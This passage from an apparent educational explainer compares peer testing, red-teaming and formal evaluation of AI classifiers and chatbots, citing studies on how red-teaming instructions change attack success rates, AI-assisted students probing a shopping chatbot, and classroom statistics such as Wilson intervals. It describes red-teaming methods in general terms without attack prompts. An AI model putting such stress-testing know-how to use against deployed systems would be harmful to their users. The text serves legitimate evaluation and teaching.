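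Peers can also test earlier, because builder-led testing takes place while the model is still changing. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after the software was finished, and four described red-teaming just before release. By then, a serious finding can delay the launch. One interviewee recalled his boss hinting that the red team should let the blue team, which defends the system, win.

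### Why finding nothing proves little

One repeatable failure proves that a system can fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean the risks are low, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

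Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one ordinary conversation out of 1,000. Testers who hold 300 ordinary conversations in total have about a 74% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.999^300). If the public then holds a million conversations a day, about 1,000 of them will contain a dangerous answer. A red team is more likely to find such answers because it chooses inputs likely to cause trouble, but its results then don't show how often trouble occurs in ordinary use. The same failure rate would matter much less in the plush toy, because a few children using it 1,000 times in total would hear roughly one wrong tune.

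Repeating the exercise may not help much. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that the results depend heavily on who does the testing, so another round with a team recruited in the same way doesn't necessarily cover more. Bengio and colleagues add that the instructions and the number of rounds can also change the results, and that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming produces reproducible findings. A clean report also goes out of date when the developer updates the system, as a worksheet does when a builder retrains her classifier.

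### How instructions change the results

After their review, Feffer and colleagues ran an experiment on red-teaming instructions. They took five instruction sheets from real human red-teaming exercises run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each sheet for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The least detailed version named only the kind of harm, the next named a narrower category within it, and the most detailed added one specific harm.

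An AI attacker then wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
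| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail varied by kind of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for harms to autonomy and for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. A rule such as "always be specific" would therefore have helped with one kind of harm and hurt with the other two. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical difference between models (1.31).

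The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original sheets, so something else about those sheets may explain the differences. The study also measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many different weaknesses they exposed. The attackers were AI models, which may react to wording differently from people.

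There is some evidence that a short lesson can strongly affect what people test for. In a workshop with 17 teenagers, Solyst and Peng had them look for problems before and after a 15-minute lesson on bias. The share of inputs concerning identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% to 48% after the lesson. Inputs that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%, and technical faults fell from 22% to 6% of the problems found. The second round was about half as long and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from the teenagers using up their first ideas. Still, the lesson was intended to improve their auditing, and it also seems to have drawn them away from other problems.

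When testers find a few harms under one set of instructions, that result may therefore depend as much on the instructions as on the system. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing the instructions along with the results. A class can do this by attaching its briefing to the worksheet. It could also give half the testers an open request, such as "find anything wrong with this toy", and ask the other half to find out when the toy mishears "row".

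### What non-experts notice

Professional red-teamers often know little about the people who will use the system. Ren and colleagues found that few of their interviewees drew on research with users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to "only consumers". One interviewee tried to imagine the user's point of view. Another worked for a company that recruited users as testers, but it chose particularly aggressive ones to play the attackers, so they were poor representatives of ordinary customers.

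Contact with users can reveal problems that neither engineers nor subject experts expect. An engineer on an AI therapy product told Ren and colleagues that psychologists had helped guide its training. The psychologists' standard questionnaires worked well in a clinic, but users became impatient when an AI asked the questions, so the team shortened the questionnaires.

The teenagers in Solyst and Peng's workshop knew things that a company's red team might not. A girl who crocheted saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches. Another knew enough about sharks to say that the image generator had drawn the wrong species. Two girls at separate tables tried the phrase "brain rot", which one of them chose because she thought only people her age used it. The missing stitches may not matter much to a company worried about dangerous answers, but they would matter to a shop that sells crochet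 patterns.

The researchers agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken a system. This suggests that false alarms were rare, although the researchers could see the teenagers' reasoning when they judged the entries. Their agreement doesn't show how many problems the teenagers overlooked. Most of the teenagers had some experience with computing, so other teenagers might do less well.

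*WeAudit* reports a larger study, in which 45 students at an American university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. They worked alone for 40 minutes and could then take part in an online discussion for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the pictures from two different prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Peers could make the same kind of comparison with a classifier by having two people say the same word in turn.

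The students' reports focused heavily on race and gender, even though the website showed them which topics other students had neglected. Of the 205 labels they attached to show who might be harmed, 37% named race and 32% gender. Testers also don't always draw on personal experience unprompted. In a preliminary study for the same project, only one of 11 adults did so before the researchers told them to. It may help to ask testers directly what they know or do that the builder doesn't.

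The project also shows how a majority vote can discard the reports that make such testers useful. The researchers asked 84 online workers to check the reports, and on average about 80% of them understood why the reporter considered the pictures harmful. In a few cases, though, most of the checkers missed a harm that the whole research team understood. The researchers suspect that few checkers belonged to the same groups as these reporters.

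### What experts can reach

A tester who can only try inputs and watch the answers cannot find some failures. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees helped to test weather-prediction software, and his team found that they could pause the sensors linked to the AI system. The defenders could not fix this because the weakness was in the architecture of the whole system. Managers were furious about the discovery and ordered the team to stop. A peer who looked only at the forecasts would have had little chance of finding the weakness.

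Other failures are in plain view, but only a specialist can recognise them. Park and colleagues mention mushroom guides on Amazon, apparently written by AI, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste, which foraging experts consider life-threatening. A reader who knew nothing about mushrooms could study such a guide carefully and still find it clear and helpful.

Specialist knowledge can also narrow the search for bugs. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look from that angle and become less creative.

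There are also failures that children shouldn't look for. Red-teamers may have to read or view violent and sexual material, which OpenAI's paper warns can cause psychological harm. Solyst and Peng rightly told their teenage participants not to enter anything inappropriate for school, which left adults to test for failures involving such material. Even adults may get little help coping with it, since most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support.

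Neither the TikTok audit nor any of these studies gave peers and a professional red team the same system and compared what each group found independently. Park and colleagues also mention an event at the hacking conference DEF CON, where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tested chatbots. Such an event could allow this comparison if the organisers recorded each participant's experience, time spent and findings.

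*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) suggests that a mixed team could avoid some of the weaknesses of both experts and non-technical testers. *Reality Check* (2025) likewise presents red-teaming by the public as an addition to expert work that widens the range of risks tested.

A hypothetical example shows how combining experts and peers can find more failures than spending the same budget on either group alone. A model has ten failures that take technical knowledge to find and ten that depend on who uses it. An expert finds each technical failure with probability 0.5 and each user-dependent failure with probability 0.1. For a peer, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.3. If one expert costs as much as five peers, the same budget buys two experts, who find about nine of the 20 failures, or ten peers, who find about 12. One expert and five peers find about 14. Twenty peers would cost twice as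 much and find only about 13, because they would mostly rediscover the user-dependent failures.

### Students with AI assistants

AI programs might supply some of the skill that non-experts lack. Park and colleagues gave 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, two 12-minute periods to find failures in their shopping chatbot. The students worked without help in one period, and in the other they had three AI assistants that suggested messages to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students had the assistants first.

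| | Without AI assistants | With AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by all students | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that caused a failure, as judged by the students | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Different approaches per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Kinds of product per student | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Kinds of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Messages rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

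At these rates, an unassisted student would need about 16 messages for an even chance of causing a failure, which would take nearly an hour at the study's pace. An assisted student would need four messages, or about 11 minutes. These figures are based on averages, and results differed widely between students. Thirty students had a higher success rate with the assistants, six had a lower one, and 35 found nothing in either period.

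The assistants widened the range of each student's search, but not that of the whole group. With or without them, the students together tried every approach on the researchers' list and covered every kind of failure. A class that pools its results may therefore gain less range from the assistants than individual students do. The assistants' suggestions could also narrow a search, and six students said their later ideas had followed the assistant's.

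It is harder to say whether the findings were any better. The students judged their own success, and the assistant may have made them more likely to see failures by flagging them. It flagged 275 of the 310 messages, but the students counted only 51 as successes. They still kept its category for 264 of the 275 and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it." The longer reports are therefore poor evidence of more careful testing.

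Even the messages that students wrote themselves succeeded more often when the assistants were available (12.9% versus 4.4%). The students may have learned from the suggestions, or they may have judged the answers more harshly. Park and colleagues propose that experts judge the conversations without knowing which students had help. Until someone does this, students who use such an assistant would be wise to try their own ideas first and write down their judgments before looking at the flags.

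### Matching testers to failures

Peers are well suited to finding failures that depend on who uses a model and where, as long as they differ from the builder in relevant ways. For example, testers with high voices are more useful than a security specialist for finding out that a toy mishears high voices. When a failure harms a particular group, members of that group may notice what others overlook. *WeAudit* describes a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and noticed that disabled people appeared mainly in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely and inactive.

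A mushroom expert should test a classifier that labels mushrooms as edible, because nobody else can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Someone who understands security should examine a toy that sends recordings over the internet, however well it recognises "row". Adults who have agreed to the work and have support should do any testing that involves disturbing material. Most of the workshop projects, such as the dance game, raise none of these concerns, and a red team would add little to a good peer session.

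When a model needs expert testing, peers can suggest where the expert should start. In the voice-controlled lamp example, a cough switched the lamp off. The students might treat this as a nuisance and record more coughs for the background class. An expert might ask what else the builder plans to connect, since the same mistake would be far more serious if "off" silenced a medical alarm.

To make such a lead useful, the class should send the complete worksheet row, a saved copy of the model and the factsheet. It should also send the rows that testers marked "unsure" and the tests that went as expected. Park and colleagues' display for practitioners includes unsuccessful attempts too.

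The expert should search alone before reading the peer testers' findings. Students in the *WeAudit* study who looked at many examples often submitted variations on them, and an expert with a list of leads could easily do the same. Searching separately also gives the class two lists to compare, so it can estimate how many failures both searches missed. Afterwards, the expert's findings can become planned rows on the next peer worksheet if they are safe for the class to try.

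## Peer testing compared with formal evaluation

Peers and red teams both deliberately look for failures, so neither can tell a builder how often her model fails in everyday use. She needs a formal evaluation to measure that, testing the model on a sample of everyday use and counting its mistakes. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the sample represents everyday use, and peers often discover cases the sample left out.

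### From everyday use to a score

The builder of the voice-controlled lamp would start by writing down which uses she wants to measure. She might choose anyone in her class speaking to the lamp from up to three metres away, at school or at home, plus the other sounds the lamp picks up in those rooms. Statisticians call this the population. She then draws lots to decide who speaks, in which room and from what distance, because she would probably pick whatever was convenient if she chose for herself. She records each input and writes down its correct class before running the model on it, and she keeps the recordings out of the training data.

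ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), a specification from two international standards bodies, sets similar conditions. Test data should represent the intended use and must not overlap with the training data. One of its examples is a classifier that tells native from non-native speakers of Spanish. If both sets include the same person, even in different recordings, the classifier can score well by recognising that person, which won't help it with strangers. Each speaker should therefore appear in only one set, which means that nobody whose voice trained the lamp should help to test it.

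Suppose ten classmates each say "on" twice and "off" twice, and make two other sounds. A confusion matrix shows how the model classified the 60 recordings:

| Correct class | Answer "on" | Answer "off" | Answer "background" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| off | 4 | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| background | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tests, which here is (19 + 15 + 20)/60, or 90%. The rows show the errors. The model recognised "off" only 15 times out of 20, and when it was wrong it usually answered "on". The columns show how reliable each answer is. All 15 "off" answers were right, but only 19 of the 23 "on" answers were.

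The builder can also split the results by speaker to find problems that the overall accuracy doesn't show. Suppose five classmates have low voices and five have high ones, and the model gets 29 of 30 recordings right for the low voices and 25 of 30 for the high ones, which is 90% overall. If all five mistakes with high voices were on "off", the lamp ignored or misread half of those speakers' ten attempts to switch it off.

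Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. A lamp picks up far more coughs, footsteps and conversation than commands. If 95% of the sounds are background, a lamp that never responds is 95% accurate. ISO/IEC therefore suggest adding measures such as macro-averages, which give each class equal weight. The lamp that never responds gets 0%, 0% and 100% on the three classes, an average of 33%, while the lamp in the table averages 90%.

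### How much 30 tests can show

A model that gets 27 of 30 randomly chosen inputs right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but another 30 inputs would probably give a slightly different figure. If the true accuracy is p, the observed share in n independent tests typically differs from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n), and in about 95% of samples it differs by less than 1.96 times that amount. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, contains every value of p that would put the observed share within that distance. If s is the observed share and z = 1.96, its two ends are

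(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 27 correct out of 30, this gives an interval of about 74% to 97%. The observed 90% is 16 percentage points above the lower end, roughly twice the typical difference of 8 points for a true accuracy of 74%. With 270 correct out of 300, the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%.

A model that passes 30 independent tests in a row could still have a failure rate of nearly one in ten. If it fails with probability p, it passes all 30 with probability (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. That value of p is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing three by the number of tests, which gives 3/30 = 10%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To bring the limit down to 1%, the builder would need about 300 tests without a failure.

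In the table, the lamp made no mistakes on 20 background sounds, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, 200 such sounds in an evening would switch it on or off about 28 times.

### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

Suppose peers test the lamp on 30 inputs that they expect it to get wrong, and it fails on 15. The Wilson formula gives an interval from 33% to 67%, but this doesn't estimate how often the lamp fails in everyday use, because the formula assumes that the inputs were chosen at random.

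The testers could find 15 failures in 30 tries whether the lamp's overall failure rate in use is low or high. Suppose the lamp fails on half of all awkward inputs, such as whispers and coughs, and on 2% of ordinary ones. If awkward inputs make up 4% of its inputs, it fails about 4% of the time overall. If they make up 40%, it fails about 21% of the time.

Two such logs also cannot show which model is better. A builder might fix all 15 failures her classmates found, and they might then find another 15 by trying stranger inputs. The count would be the same even though the model had improved. Even a planned grid of voices and rooms gives a failure rate only for its own mix of inputs, unless that mix matches everyday use or the builder weights each cell by how often it occurs there.

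### A precise score from the wrong room

In a formal evaluation, a builder can do all the arithmetic correctly and still measure the wrong thing, because her own tests tend to resemble her training data.

For example, the hypothetical sound classifier scored about 98% on its builder's own recordings but misclassified strangers' voices two times in five. If that 98% came from 196 correct answers out of 200, the interval would run from 95% to 99%. This interval accounts only for chance in which recordings of her voice were tested, so it doesn't show how well the classifier works for strangers. Testing 2,000 of her recordings would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix this.

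Testing the model on one word from each of 30 strangers would be far more useful. If it got 18 of the words right, the confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 42% to 75%, which is wide but well below 95%.

Webcam pictures can mislead a builder even more. Pictures taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so if a program sets some aside at random for testing, almost every one closely matches a picture in the training data.

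Models built in schools are often "brittle", as Tedre and colleagues put it, meaning that a small change in the surroundings can make them nearly useless. The researchers mention children who discovered this when they tried their mood-recognition system in a place with a different background.

Sometimes differences in equipment mislead a classifier. In another ISO/IEC example, all the pictures of cats are sharp and all the pictures of dogs are blurred, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart by resolution instead of by animal. It would still score well on a test set with the same flaw. This could easily happen in a classroom if one pupil photographs all the ghosts with a new phone and another photographs all the flowers with an old laptop.

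### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Even a representative sample can miss failures that are rare but serious. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) studied classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier is right about 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a person checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page it had missed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged.

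The researchers instead paid online workers to look for pages that the classifier got wrong. The workers earned one cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for each mistake they found, and other people checked their finds. The researchers needed several attempts to get the rules right. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the system began showing the classifier's answer immediately, many chose the easier task of submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong.

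The final version had a separate task for each kind of mistake and paid more for mistakes the classifier had made with higher confidence. A company can have a person check uncertain cases, but it has no obvious reason to check an answer given with 100% confidence.

For comparison, students inspected a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. This usually finds more mistakes than a plain random sample because it includes more pages classified with low confidence. For hate speech, the classifier was still wrong on 27% of the pages the players submitted, compared with 9% of those the students inspected. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. A quarter of the mistakes the players found were pages classified as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the mistakes in the students' sample were pages classified with low confidence.

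Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the mistakes the players found, and it could distinguish the wrongly flagged pages from the wrongly passed ones fairly well. This suggests that the players had found whole areas where the classifier failed, not just isolated errors. The new model did poorly on the mistakes from the students' sample, and a model trained on the students' mistakes did poorly on the players', so the two methods seem to find different kinds of failure.

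The gap between 27% and 9% probably exaggerates the players' efficiency. They could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so the figures may leave out many pages they tried and dropped. The researchers also didn't compare the cost of each mistake or the time it took to find. Neither percentage is the classifier's failure rate. The researchers could estimate that rate from the students' sample by weighting each band by its share of all pages, but the players' pages have no such weights.

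The idea has spread to image classification. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge in which participants looked for images that leading classifiers got wrong.

A class can copy the scoring, much as *Breakable Machine* does with its leaderboard. It should hold separate contests for missed commands and false alarms, because otherwise students will probably all look for whichever is easier to find.

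### Shared test sets at home and at camp

Beat the Machine separated the people who built the model from those who attacked it. In Co-ML, a tablet app from Apple, the same small group does both. Each person photographs objects with their own tablet, and the pictures go into a shared training set. When somebody photographs an object to test the model, the app saves that picture in a shared test set, whereas Teachable Machine's live view keeps no record of tests. After each retraining, Co-ML classifies all the test pictures again and lists the mistakes first.

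Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2023) watched three families use the Co-ML app in two-hour sessions. *Collaborative Machine Learning Model Building with Families Using Co-ML* describes one family in detail, two parents and their sons aged 11 and 14, who trained a classifier to recognize a jar of sauce, a packet of spaghetti, a pot and a spoon. The classifier mistook the spaghetti for the spoon. The family suggested several explanations, including the spoon's shine, its length and a blurred camera. Then the younger son noticed that most of the training pictures showed the packet close up, and he added 23 pictures of the whole packet. His brother deleted 28 pictures, many of which had more than one object in view.

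The app also has a game that names an object every five seconds for 90 seconds and gives points for the model's confidence in the right answer. Between the family's two games, the average confidence for spaghetti rose from 0% to 68%, but their total score fell slightly, and the model now classified the pot as a spoon. The younger son had also found that it predicted "spoon" when only the tablecloth was in view. He worked out that this happened because the spoon was the thinnest object, so its pictures showed the most background.

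A 90-second game has at most 18 rounds, or four or five per object, so a small change in the total could be luck. A more serious problem is that the family trained and tested the model with the same objects at the same kitchen table. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably worked only in a narrow range of conditions. They suggest keeping a second jar of sauce from another brand just for testing, or testing on a different worktop.

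*Co-ML* (Tseng, Davidson and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial of the app at a two-week summer camp in New York for girls and non-binary teenagers. The 18 participants, aged 15 to 18, worked in teams of three and had nine and a half hours to build a classifier and put it into a phone app.

| Project | Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House plants | 657 | 174 | 93% |
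| Items to donate | 985 | 203 | 89% |
| Leftover ingredients | 1,187 | 157 | 89% |
| Make-up brands | 1,609 | 253 | 86% |
| Food items | 1,521 | 302 | 82% |
| Clothing brands | 399 | 231 | 51% |

Reviewing the failures together helped the teams find gaps in their training data. All three members of the plant team separately found that the model mistook a pothos, a leafy climbing plant, for a succulent in photos taken from above. They suspected that the model was responding to visible soil, so they added pictures of the pothos with soil in view. The model then identified the pothos correctly but labeled a succulent as a pothos.

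The clothing team photographed some garments from a laptop screen and noticed reflections in the test pictures that the model misclassified. They found similar reflections in the training pictures and deleted about 20 of those pictures. In the food team, only one person's training pictures included a hand, and those pictures showed an orange, so the model classified anything in a hand as an orange.

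The students found it harder to decide how many pictures each class needed. The make-up team began with 100 pictures of each brand, then added more only for brands that the model confused. The plant team did much the same, and ended up with 30% of its training pictures showing the pothos and 9% showing the orchid, which looked like nothing else in the set. Unequal numbers are sensible for training, but in a test set they can make overall accuracy misleading. Only 5% of the make-up team's test pictures, about 13, showed Neutrogena, so the model could have got all of them wrong and still reached 95% accuracy.

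The students also had difficulty varying their pictures in one well-lit classroom. They used coloured cloths as backgrounds, and half the teams added pictures from the internet, but one participant said her team had also wanted darker lighting. Most training and test pictures came from the same room, so the models may be less accurate elsewhere than the table shows.

The teams also used their test pictures to decide what to fix. Each student retrained the model an average of 13 times, often after looking at its mistakes. This is a good way to improve a model, but the pictures then no longer provide an independent test of it. ISO/IEC forbid using information from the test set to adjust a model's settings, and recommend a separate validation set for that purpose.

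The two studies show that beginners can collect a couple of hundred test pictures in a few days and learn from the models' failures. Neither study compared groups with people working alone, so they don't measure how much sharing helped.

### Turning peer findings into a test set

A class can combine the two methods by letting peers find out what to test and then measuring the model's performance on it with new examples.

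First, everyone explores for 20 minutes. The log contains 14 failures, which the class sorts into four conditions: a desk fan running within a metre of the laptop, a speaker three metres away, a quiet voice, and short sounds that aren't words.

Six classmates then record only test examples, and the other six can supply new training data, so no voice ends up in both sets. Each test speaker makes five recordings in each condition. For the fan, distance and quiet voice, they say "on" twice and "off" twice and record one other sound. For the last condition, all five recordings are of sounds such as coughs and claps. Each speaker also makes ten recordings of everyday use, with the room, distance and input chosen at random. That makes 30 recordings per person and 180 in all, or about an hour's work at 20 seconds each.

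The test set excludes the failures found during exploration, because retesting on them would make any repair look more effective than it is. Evaluators can also use new examples to check the testers' explanations.

Before the builder retrains the model, the class freezes the test set. Someone copies it to a memory stick and writes down the date and the number of files, and after that nobody adds, deletes or relabels anything. If the class waited until after the retraining, someone might be tempted to drop an "unfair" recording that the new model got wrong. The builder receives the scores but not the recordings, so she can't tune the model to them.

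She runs both versions on the whole set. The results might look like this:

| Recordings | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 54 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Fan running | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Three metres away | 21 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Quiet voice | 24 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Coughs, claps and other short sounds | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Only the top row estimates how often the lamp works in practice. The old model's column totals 126 out of 180, or 70%, which is too low an estimate because the class deliberately collected so many difficult recordings.

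The top row is also less precise than it looks. For 54 out of 60, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 95%, but it assumes independent tests, and ten recordings of one person tend to succeed or fail together. If each person makes m recordings and any two of them have a correlation of r, then n recordings are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the 60 recordings are worth only about 11, and the interval widens to between 61% and 98%. Sixty people making one recording each would avoid this problem, so if the class can borrow another class for ten minutes, it should.

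Comparing the two versions person by person is more informative. Suppose the fan score rose for all six speakers. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The quiet-voice score might have fallen for two speakers, risen for one and stayed the same for three. That is too little evidence to show that the repair did harm, but it is a good reason to record more quiet voices before relying on the new version.

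After a few rounds of repairs, the builder can add the old test recordings to her training data. The class then explores again and makes a new test set with different speakers. The class should keep the everyday part the same size each time, even when the list of difficult conditions grows. Otherwise, it will gradually lose its only estimate of ordinary performance.

### What official guidance adds

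ISO/IEC's specification would require more documentation than this, including the model's settings and any known ways in which the recording method affected the training data. A class could note the microphone used for each recording and check that no type of sound came mainly from one device. The specification also covers measures of speed, which would matter if a lamp gave the right answer five seconds late, and comparison with a suitable baseline, such as the lamp that never responds.

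Formal evaluation also includes statistical tests for comparing models. The McNemar test, for example, uses only inputs that one model got right and the other got wrong, like the 16-to-1 split between the two copies of the singing toy. Other methods account for making several comparisons at once. The lamp's results have five rows. If each row had a 5% chance of showing a difference through luck alone, and the rows were independent, the chance of at least one false result would be about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which sets a limit of 1% for each row. Even the rise for all six speakers doesn't meet that limit, because its probability by chance is one in 64, or 1.6%. If a seventh speaker had also improved, the probability would be one in 128, or 0.8%, which is below the limit.

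The British standards body BSI lists the ISO/IEC specification as current but under review. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on broader guidance. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 6 October, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests that suit their own goals. It covers everything from simple statistical models to AI agents. NIST is also drafting a standard that will provide a general framework for testing, without concentrating on particular methods. A teacher may find this standard useful for deciding what to measure, but will probably have to work out the number of recordings herself.
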